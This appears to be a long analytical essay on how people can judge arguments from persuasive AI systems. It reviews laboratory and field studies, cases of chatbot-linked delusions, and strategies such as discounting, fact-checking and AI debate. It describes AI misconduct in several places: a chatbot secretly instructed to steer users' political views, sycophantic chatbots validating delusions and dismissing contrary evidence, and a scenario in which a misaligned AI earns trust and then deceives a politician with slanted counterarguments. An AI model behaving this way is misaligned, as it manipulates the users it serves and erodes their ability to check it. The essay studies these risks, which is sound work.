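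The AI's influence declined during the quiz. On the first question, people went along with the AI about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader, but this gap shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders' influence stayed the same. Participants had no feedback on their answers during the quiz, so anything they learned must have come from the conversations or from noticing that the AI was wrong on questions they could already answer. By the end, 91% of those who had talked to the AI thought their partner was an AI.

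This decline is the closest thing in these experiments to people gradually learning that a persuader is more skilled than they assumed. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to recognise the AI's style, or that its novelty may have worn off. Their results for the decline combine right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If people had only become less willing to listen, they would have rejected more true answers as well as more false ones, and would not have become more accurate overall.

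### Has anyone found a correction of the right size?

Some people in Enke's experiment made exactly the right correction. They knew the source's selection rule and could calculate what it had left out, and the source was not trying to mislead them. The result is therefore little evidence on whether people can correct for a persuader whose methods they have to guess.

None of the experiments with AI sources shows that people correct by the right amount. Showing this requires a standard for how much each argument should have changed people's beliefs. Gallegos and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Wei and colleagues all studied opinions, which have no correct posterior. Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared their participants with a Bayesian model, which fitted the answers well. But the model's values for argument strength and sender reliability came from other people's ratings, so the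 good fit shows that people were consistent with one another, not that they were right.

The same gap makes it hard to tell a well-judged correction from blanket distrust. The disclosure of intent halved persuasion, but participants may have rejected sound evidence as readily as unsound evidence. Someone who refuses to listen to any AI would have looked like the most successful participant in that experiment. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, the same person would have scored 70%, slightly above the average for people who talked to the AI, but would have missed the 12 points the AI added when it was right.

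None of these experiments varied both the persuader's skill and what listeners expected of it. Gallegos and colleagues varied who people thought had written a message but kept the message the same. Hackenburg and colleagues made the same AI more or less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, but did not vary what listeners expected. Schoenegger and colleagues came closest, since human and AI persuaders differed in skill and listeners had to guess which they faced. About half of those talking to a person thought they were talking to an AI. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, and listeners could believe they were talking to an AI without having a view of how skilled it was.

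### The missing experiment

An experiment on the central question would therefore need to lead people to expect one level of skill and then show them another. Researchers could use two versions of one AI system, one restricted to short, slow messages and one unrestricted. They would first use independent judges, as in the experiment proposed earlier, to measure how often each version finds a strong argument for right and for wrong answers. Suppose the restricted version matched the ordinary advocate's figures and the unrestricted version matched the highly skilled advocate's.

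Participants would then practise on one version, seeing the correct answer after each question, until they had a good idea of how far to trust it. Half would continue with that version, and the rest would switch to the other without warning. Neither group would see the answers from then on. The table shows what should happen when participants, starting from 50%, hear their first strong argument after practice.

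| Practised on | Now faces | Belief if she relies on her practice | Belief the argument deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary | Highly skilled | 75% | 51% |
| Highly skilled | Ordinary | 51% | 75% |
| Highly skilled | Highly skilled | 51% | 51% |

In the second row, the persuader is more capable than the listener expected. In the third, the listener is so suspicious that she discards good evidence.

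The important result would be how the listener's beliefs change over the following questions. Even if she never learns the answers, she can notice how often the persuader produces a strong argument. If it argues for the right answer half the time, the ordinary version will produce one on 40% of questions and the highly skilled version on 92.5%. Suppose she still thinks there is a 10% chance that the persuader is highly skilled. After strong arguments on five questions in a row, she should raise that chance to 88%. If the sixth argument is also strong, her belief in the answer it supports should be only 53%, compared with 70% after a strong argument on the first question.

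Weak arguments should still lower her belief from 50% to 33% on every question, because they are equally informative from both versions. This distinguishes a real correction from blanket distrust. A listener who has worked out the persuader's skill will discount only its strong arguments. One who ignores the arguments will stay near 50%, and one who has turned against the persuader will lower her belief after every argument.

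The same experiment could test what kind of warning helps. Some participants could be told only that the AI wants to persuade them, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. Others could be told how often it had found a strong argument for a right answer and for a wrong one. On the first question, people who can use those figures should already come close to the values in the table's final column, without needing five more questions to learn about the AI.

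## Evidence from everyday use

In most persuasion experiments, participants agree to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Outside the laboratory, people mostly use chatbots for their own purposes, so a persuader first needs an opportunity to make its case.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. The second group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered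 a natural opening. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week but chose their own topics.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income, which should have suited a hidden persuader because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs or money.

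| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The margin of error for the hidden effect runs from zero to 0.069, and the one-point change in support could easily be chance.

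The hidden persuader rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its group had had a conversation that mentioned the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other issues would have given it even fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

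But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who heard at least one argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. These people heard a passing remark in a conversation about something else, often weeks before the final survey. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and the survey questions followed immediately.

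Timing seems to matter. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, a quarter of the words would produce an effect of about 0.09, so these recent remarks were not weak for their length. That comparison is rough, because people chose what to talk about on the last day. However, people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those whose conversations had offered the fewest, even though they went on to hear more than twice as many arguments.

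Before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the same platform in which the chatbot did not have to find a chance to raise its topic. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took either a favourable or a balanced line. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topic was different, but the effect was about five times that of the hidden campaign on basic income. The field experiment is therefore good evidence that a discreet persuader struggles to reach people, but much weaker evidence that people resist its arguments once they hear them.

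Participants with the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it, though they trusted and used it as much as the others did. People recognised the persuasion far more clearly in the open conversation, but it still shifted their views ten times as much.

A determined company could do more than this experiment did. The chatbot could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and it had no special training in persuasion. But more forceful persuasion would be easier to notice.

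### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the adverts had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

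In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) offers an explanation: persuading people is easy, but getting their attention is difficult. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, cites an estimate that AI campaigning costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a better argument does not reduce.

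The 1.7% reply rate supports this explanation. In Velez and colleagues' open conversation, support shifted by 21 percentage points. If everyone who replied to the campaign had moved that far, it would have gained only about 0.4 points among all the voters it texted. A chatbot could be as persuasive as the laboratory studies suggest and still have almost no visible effect on an election.

The evidence from the polls is weaker. An AI-generated advert is not a conversation with an AI, so its failure is weak evidence about the conversations that researchers have tested. If the adverts had changed minds before the last polls, those polls would already have included the effect. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts. The evidence on influence operations is incomplete because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the more successful ones may be harder to catch.

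Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI systems probably do not outperform professionals in the real world, but adds that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive they are. Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes building relationships and capturing attention, which a single conversation about a policy tests poorly.

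Even with random assignment and thousands of participants, Velez and colleagues could not tell a one-point change in support from chance. If a company gave its chatbot the same hidden instruction for all users, there would be no comparison group. The attempt would be easier to detect than its effect. As Velez and colleagues point out, hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

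People also sometimes raise political subjects themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, though only 0.51% were about elections or voting. A persuader does not need to bring up politics in these conversations, but the people who start them may be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

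### People who became convinced of false beliefs

A user who wants to discuss a belief for hours gives a chatbot the kind of attention that political campaigns rarely get. Chandra and colleagues introduce their simulations with two such cases from press reports. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

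Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they went on believing. In the simulations, a user who learns that a chatbot is highly sycophantic generally stops relying on it. Real users may suspect flattery without working out how much of what they have heard depends on it, or they may not mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical while others accepted it. One of those who accepted it described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

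*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human labels 78% of the time in a test sample. In more than a third of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and it sometimes dismissed evidence against their beliefs. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as after other messages. The logs cannot show whether such messages kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed were more likely to send and receive them.

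OpenAI replied that the study covered a small group of people selected because they had reported harm, and that it did not reflect typical use or the company's newest models, according to Business Standard (2026). The first objection is correct. On the second, *DelusionEval* (2026) used conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals to test how more recent chatbots would respond at the same points, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. Because the test measures only what chatbots write, it cannot show whether the replies would convince a new user.

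The largest set of cases comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health, 95 from the people affected and 90 from others who knew them. Clinically experienced raters judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Four reports described a death by suicide.

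As Morrin and colleagues stress, these reports cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Nobody verified the accounts, and there was no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily without harm. Some people may have developed a delusion first and then talked to a chatbot about it. In 29% of cases, the raters initially disagreed about whether a report described delusions.

It is also unclear how many of these people were already vulnerable. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand accounts but only 9% of the others, whose questionnaire did not ask about it. Press accounts also differ on this. Chandra and colleagues say Torres had no history of mental illness, while *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a man, apparently in the same case, as emotionally fragile after a breakup.

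The studies are not fully independent either. Morrin and colleagues' reports all came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The group also supplied some of the chat logs and the count of almost 300 cases that Chandra and colleagues cite.

Where a report gave a date, the harm usually began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but more people were using chatbots by then, which could also explain the timing.

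### How common is it?

The best estimate from 2026 is per conversation rather than per person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about 1 in 1,300, the chatbot's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or fabricating information. In 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a likely lower bound, because people may act on a false belief without saying so in the conversation.

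The distorted beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and many were probably much milder than delusions, so neither figure is a rate of delusional spirals. The share of users affected depends on how these conversations are spread across users. If each user has 500 conversations a year and the 0.048% are scattered at random, about 21% of users would have at least one such conversation in a year. If each affected user instead had 250 of them, only about 0.1% of users would be affected.

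*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not separate delusions associated with AI from other psychosis, and some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest why users do not correct themselves. Chatbots distorted beliefs more often by validating what users already thought than by inventing information. In one group of conversations, users with growing fears of persecution repeatedly asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as proof. They were testing their beliefs by asking the source whose reliability was in doubt. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over their judgement received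 more approval than average.

### When good cover letters became cheap

Employers faced a related problem after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because almost anyone could then produce a good application letter tailored to the job. Such letters used to take effort, so they suggested that the applicant was able and interested.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this change on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. They calculated how much less a worker with a less tailored proposal would have to charge to have the same chance of being hired.

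Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth as much to a worker as bidding $26 less. By the spring of 2024, it was worth $11 to $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so this comparison understates the change. Among applications that employers probably read, the value of one extra point in the score fell from about $9 to $3.

Employers were right to care less about tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones, and those who made this effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Afterwards, the quality of a hired worker's proposal no longer predicted success. If employers cared only about success, they had made only about two-thirds of the necessary correction after more than a year. But they may have had other reasons to prefer a tailored proposal, such as expecting the worker to be easier to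 deal with.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million job applications on Freelancer.com over eight months. In April 2023, the site gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by how closely each letter's wording matched the job description. Once the tool was available, the link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, and the link with being offered the job disappeared. The decline appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the period studied.

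Learning may not explain all of this. Employers may always have looked for real understanding of the job, which letters with matching words used to show more often. If so, the link would have weakened once the tool supplied the words without the understanding, even if employers read letters the same way as before. But two other findings suggest that employers did adjust. The link weakened more for those who had recently hired for similar work and so knew what letters used to look like. Employers also gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact.

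Reputation was a poor substitute for the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. In their simulation of a market where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the months after the tool's release, but those totals could stay much the same even if different people got the jobs.

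### Why fifty letters teach more than one argument

Employers had an easier task than someone judging a single AI persuader. Jobs in Cui and colleagues' data attracted about 50 applications on average, so an employer could quickly see that good letters had become common.

The figures for the two advocates show how much this helps. Suppose 50 people apply for a job and half of them are able. Without AI, 60% of the able applicants and 20% of the others write a strong letter, so the employer receives about 20 strong letters. With AI, the shares rise to 95% and 90%, and she receives about 46. An unusually good set of applicants could not explain this, because even if all 50 were able, they would have written only about 30 strong letters without AI. She can therefore be almost certain after a single job that strong letters have become easier to write.

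A listener who hears one strong argument has no such comparison. Even if she hears more arguments for the same claim, she may still be unsure how much of their strength comes from the persuader's skill.

The employer also finds out how well the people she hires do their work, while a listener may never learn whether a political or medical claim was true. She can also make a useful correction without knowing which applicants used AI. She only needs to know how well good letters predict good work on average, and she can then give every letter the same reduced weight. This correction is right on average, though it is unfair to able applicants who wrote their own letters.

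Correcting for the average persuader in this way still leaves a listener exposed to an unusually skilled one. If half of all persuaders are highly skilled and she cannot tell which, she will believe those too much and the ordinary ones too little, even if her estimate of their average skill is exactly right. Each new AI model can also make that estimate out of date, and she has no batch of new examples, like the 50 letters, from which to learn that it has changed.

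## Arguments about what an outmatched listener should do

If a listener suspects that an AI persuader is better at arguing than she is at judging arguments, she needs a response that does not require her to know how much better. She could refuse to change her mind, discount every argument by a fixed amount, judge the source instead of the argument, check particular claims, or hear an opponent argue the other side.

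### Refusing to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defended refusing to be persuaded. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, because they rejected unwelcome conclusions even when the arguments for them were valid. Alexander came to think that this skill would be dangerous, because a clever talker can make almost anything sound convincing. He had learned this from reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, which convinced him. The rebuttals then convinced him, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that he could not judge arguments in that field and would believe what professional archaeologists believed.

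His reason is Bayesian. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he should keep his prior. He applies this policy only to carefully constructed arguments on subjects he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

How much accuracy a listener loses by ignoring an advocate depends on the advocate's skill. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the listener has to say which. If she ignores the advocate, she is right 50% of the time. If she accepts the claim after a strong argument and rejects it after a weak one, she is right 70% of the time with the ordinary advocate (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.8), but only 52.5% of the time with the highly skilled one. Ignoring the advocate therefore lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points in the first case and 2.5 in the second,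 and she may not know which case she is in.

Refusing also preserves whatever the listener already believes. Alexander fell back on the view of experts, which is a good default, but someone who falls back on a conspiracy theory would be refusing the kind of AI conversation that has weakened such beliefs in experiments.

### Undercutting defeat

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) argues more broadly that persuasive AI could take away everyone's justification for believing things because of arguments. It relies on a distinction between two ways of losing the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall has an undercutting defeater, because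 the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. In Bayesian terms, a complete undercutting defeater brings the likelihood ratio to 1 and returns the listener to her prior, whereas a rebutting defeater can lower her confidence below it.

The argument can be set out in four steps, of which the last two spell out what the conclusion needs:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI systems will become far more persuasive than humans.
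2. Because of technical difficulties in training, these systems may well not be reliably truthful.
3. If such systems produce many of the arguments people hear, the fact that an argument seems convincing is poor evidence that its conclusion is true.
4. Someone who knows this has an undercutting defeater for the beliefs she formed because an argument convinced her.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. Great persuasive power makes arguments worthless only if it works about as well for false conclusions as for true ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, a person's agreement with the AI had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, partly because of what people already knew. On the hard puzzles that Jones and colleagues used, the ratio was about 0.93. Convincing arguments seem to lose nearly all their value as evidence on some questions and much less on others.

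The loss also depends on how common such arguments are and whether the listener can tell where an argument came from. When only some advocates use a highly skilled AI, a strong argument keeps part of its force even if she cannot tell which advocates do. The loss would not affect a belief she took from a textbook printed in 1990.

Another oddity is that the conclusion applies to the argument for it. A reader who finds the paper convincing gains a reason to distrust convincing arguments. This does not refute the paper, because she can test its premises against experiments instead of relying on how persuasive it seems.

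The paper also warns that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning. Anyone who adopts Alexander's policy runs this risk, because it is tempting to apply the policy only to unwelcome arguments. A listener who dismisses those as clever machine rhetoric and accepts the rest will drift towards what she wants to believe.

### Discounting by a fixed rule

A milder policy is to listen but count every AI argument at, say, half strength. On the logarithmic scale, this means the listener treats a strong argument from the ordinary advocate as having a likelihood ratio of 1.7 instead of 3, and moves from 50% to 63%. If the persuader is highly skilled, the listener should have moved only to 51%.

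More arguments make the error worse. After five independent strong arguments from the highly skilled persuader, she should be 57% sure of the claim, but her rule makes her 94% sure. After nine, it makes her more than 99% sure. A persuader who can keep producing strong-seeming arguments eventually overcomes any fixed discount.

A cap would hold up better. She could treat everything one source tells her as a single report with a likelihood ratio of at most 4, which could never take her from 50% to more than 80%. But 80% is enough to act on in many decisions, and a persuader can get around the cap by appearing as several sources. Six sources with a ratio of 4 each would take her from 50% to 99.98% if she treated them as independent. The cap would also keep her from going above 80% when a source gives her a valid proof, which deserves more confidence.

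### Trusting the record

People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning usually look at the expert's incentives and past accuracy instead. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Confirmation bias* that this works better than weighing the arguments. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy was 55% before the conversation and 71% after. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer than by discussing it.

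Relying on such a record assumes that the source is as reliable on the present question as it was on earlier ones. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes how this assumption could fail. In its scenario, a very capable AI tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser who is in fact loyal. The AI has given the politician a great deal of surprising advice that turned out to be correct, and ignoring one of its warnings cost the state $40 million. A think-tank report and emails from constituents back up its accusation against the adviser, but much of this support also comes from AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

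The AI in this story does not need to be a brilliant speaker, because the politician normally benefits from believing it, and anyone who stops to check everything will fall behind rivals who don't.

A perfect record cannot rule out this kind of deception. An honest AI and one that deceives only when the stakes are high enough would give the same advice when the stakes are low, so a thousand correct answers to low-stakes questions are equally likely from either one (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the politician initially thought there was a 2% chance that the AI would deceive him about something like this, he should still think so after the thousandth answer.

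That 2% matters a great deal when the claim is surprising. Suppose 1% of longtime advisers are disloyal, and an honest AI would accuse 90% of the disloyal ones and 0.1% of the loyal ones. If the politician is certain that the AI is honest, its accusation should make him 90% sure. If there is a 2% chance that the AI would make the accusation regardless, he should be only 30% sure:

- P(accusation | disloyal) = 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.902
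- P(accusation | loyal) = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021

The ratio is 43 instead of 900. A little doubt about motive therefore protects him more than any amount of attention to the record, provided he also applies that doubt to the report and the emails.

One commenter on the post replied that officials already deal with expert advisers who exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and that these advisers have influence but have not been fatal to democracies. The commenter expected AI to be similar unless decision-makers could no longer follow the issues even with the help of opposing advisers. The post's author answered that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers and leaves them to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI might summarise their documents, brief their colleagues and supply the evidence they would use to check its advice. The commenter accepted that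 decision-makers would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Slanted human advisers are tolerable because an official can ask someone else, and the author fears that officials will lose that option.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described earned trust as a form of persuasion. Barnes imagined an assistant that is so reliable on everyday matters the user can check that she also trusts it on matters she can't check, and lets it filter her news. Barnes also set a harder test, in which people are told that an AI may be lying and can fake videos, then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them trust it above their other sources for the next few days. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that the assistant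 would become possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, and a 15% chance that an AI able to pass the harder test would, but called these numbers "very made-up".

Barnes was doubtful partly because evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate, and partly because political canvassing has small effects. Later experiments have weakened the second reason, since single conversations with AI systems changed opinions more than professional canvassers did. But most of that effect faded within months, and changing an opinion on one policy is a much smaller shift than coming to trust a known liar above everyone else.

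### Checking the claims

A listener can check facts independently without judging the persuader's skill or motives. In the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2025, 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate. At that rate, a listener who properly checked five randomly chosen claims would have an 83% chance of catching at least one error.

She would catch nothing if the persuader presented only true facts, as in the example with a file of twenty. To correct for selection, she has to look for what the persuader left out.

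Checking an answer does not necessarily make people more skeptical of it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Checking works best for a formal proof. A listener who can verify every step, or run software that does, can ignore the author's skill and bias. She must still check that the theorem means what the persuader claims.

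Moral and philosophical arguments are much harder to check. The listener can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but she usually has to judge the premises by whether they seem true, and a skilled persuader can influence how they seem. Even when the premises are offered honestly, the chance that at least one is false grows with their number. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A listener who considers them one at a time may accept every one and feel committed to the conclusion.

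Training could make this worse without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer tries to make an AI system better at philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments. The system then learns to write what convinces philosophers, which may differ from what is correct. The developer could penalise highly graded arguments that turn out to be wrong, but only where someone can show that they are wrong. An AI system with good intentions could therefore be both sincerely mistaken about ethics and extremely convincing.

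### Hearing the other side

Courts let an opposing barrister reply rather than expecting jurors to estimate the first barrister's skill. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, examines when this works. In their model, interested parties can withhold information but cannot lie. A decision-maker who understands a single party's motives and knows what information it could have may need no second party, because she can draw the right conclusion from its silence. If she lacks that understanding, competition between parties does not guarantee the right decision. It can lead her there when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, someone who would gain from the right one has a reason to speak.

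Hearing advocates for opposite answers could help someone who has misjudged a persuader. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the listener mistakes highly skilled advocates for ordinary ones. The table compares hearing one advocate with hearing two who argue for opposite answers, assuming that the two advocates' successes are independent.

| What she hears | How often | Her belief | Correct belief |
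|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate, strong argument | 92.5% | 75% | 51% |
| One advocate, weak argument | 7.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Two advocates, equally strong or equally weak | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Two advocates, only one of them strong | 14% | 86% for that side | 68% for that side |

With one advocate, the listener is nearly always overconfident. With two opposing advocates, her confidence is exactly right 86% of the time, because her mistake about one cancels her mistake about the other. But the second advocate doesn't make her better at picking the right answer, which she does 52.5% of the time in both cases.

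The protection a listener gets from hearing both sides depends on the advocates being equally skilled. If a highly skilled advocate faces an ordinary one and both make strong arguments, a listener who started at 50% will stay there. She should give the skilled advocate's answer only a 26% chance of being right, because an ordinary advocate finds it much harder to make a strong argument for a false claim than for a true one.

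Length limits also affect how often the listener is right. Suppose two truthful advocates share the file of twenty facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. If each advocate presents every fact that supports its side, the listener can count them and will be right 81% of the time. If each may present only five, both will usually have five to present, so she will usually have to guess between them and will be right 53% of the time.

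### Human judges of AI debates

Researchers who study how to supervise highly capable AI systems have tested this idea by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a person. They usually compare these debates with a single AI adviser, which argues for the right answer about half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, could question GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

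| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

A single adviser did not help judges in either study. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue for the wrong one gave up their answer about half the time. Debate reduced these switches most among judges with mainstream views, who switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptical judges also improved after debates, but they may have outperformed sceptics with a single adviser only by chance.

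The larger gain in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive because the judges started below 50%, and tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, few enough that their final score of 57.6% could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that debate loosened false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it led people to the truth. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%, though that figure comes from regrouping answers the researchers had already collected. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve the results.

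Debate has also failed to help in some experiments. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate in early experiments. Later debates did when the debaters could draw on a text the judges couldn't see, though some of the benefit may have come from the debaters passing on information rather than exposing each other's bad arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing how one side presented its case moved human judges' verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

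In Recchia and colleagues' first study, reading both cases before a conversation did not significantly improve overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong. It also made people defer less to the model. On average, participants who had not read both cases treated the model's answer as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 5, while those who had read them treated it as about 2.9, close to the correct ratio of 3 for a source with 75% accuracy. But the participants who had read both cases gave final probabilities that were less accurate by a standard score, so they seem to have deferred about the right amount overall without knowing when to defer.

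Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges weaker than the debaters, so replacing an outmatched human with such a judge may not solve the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when such judges do benefit. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

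The finding suggests an easy habit worth testing, though five pairings of AI models cannot establish a rule for people. A listener could give a persuasive AI's argument to a different system, ask for its best objection, and check that objection herself.

### Who supplies the arguments

A second opinion is useful only if its source is independent of the first. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, argues that the main danger of persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political issues. On this view, the danger exists even if AI systems never become much more persuasive than people. McKenna thinks they may not, because people are naturally alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. The 2026 experiments pitting AI against elite debaters count against that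 prediction, but the argument about control doesn't depend on it.

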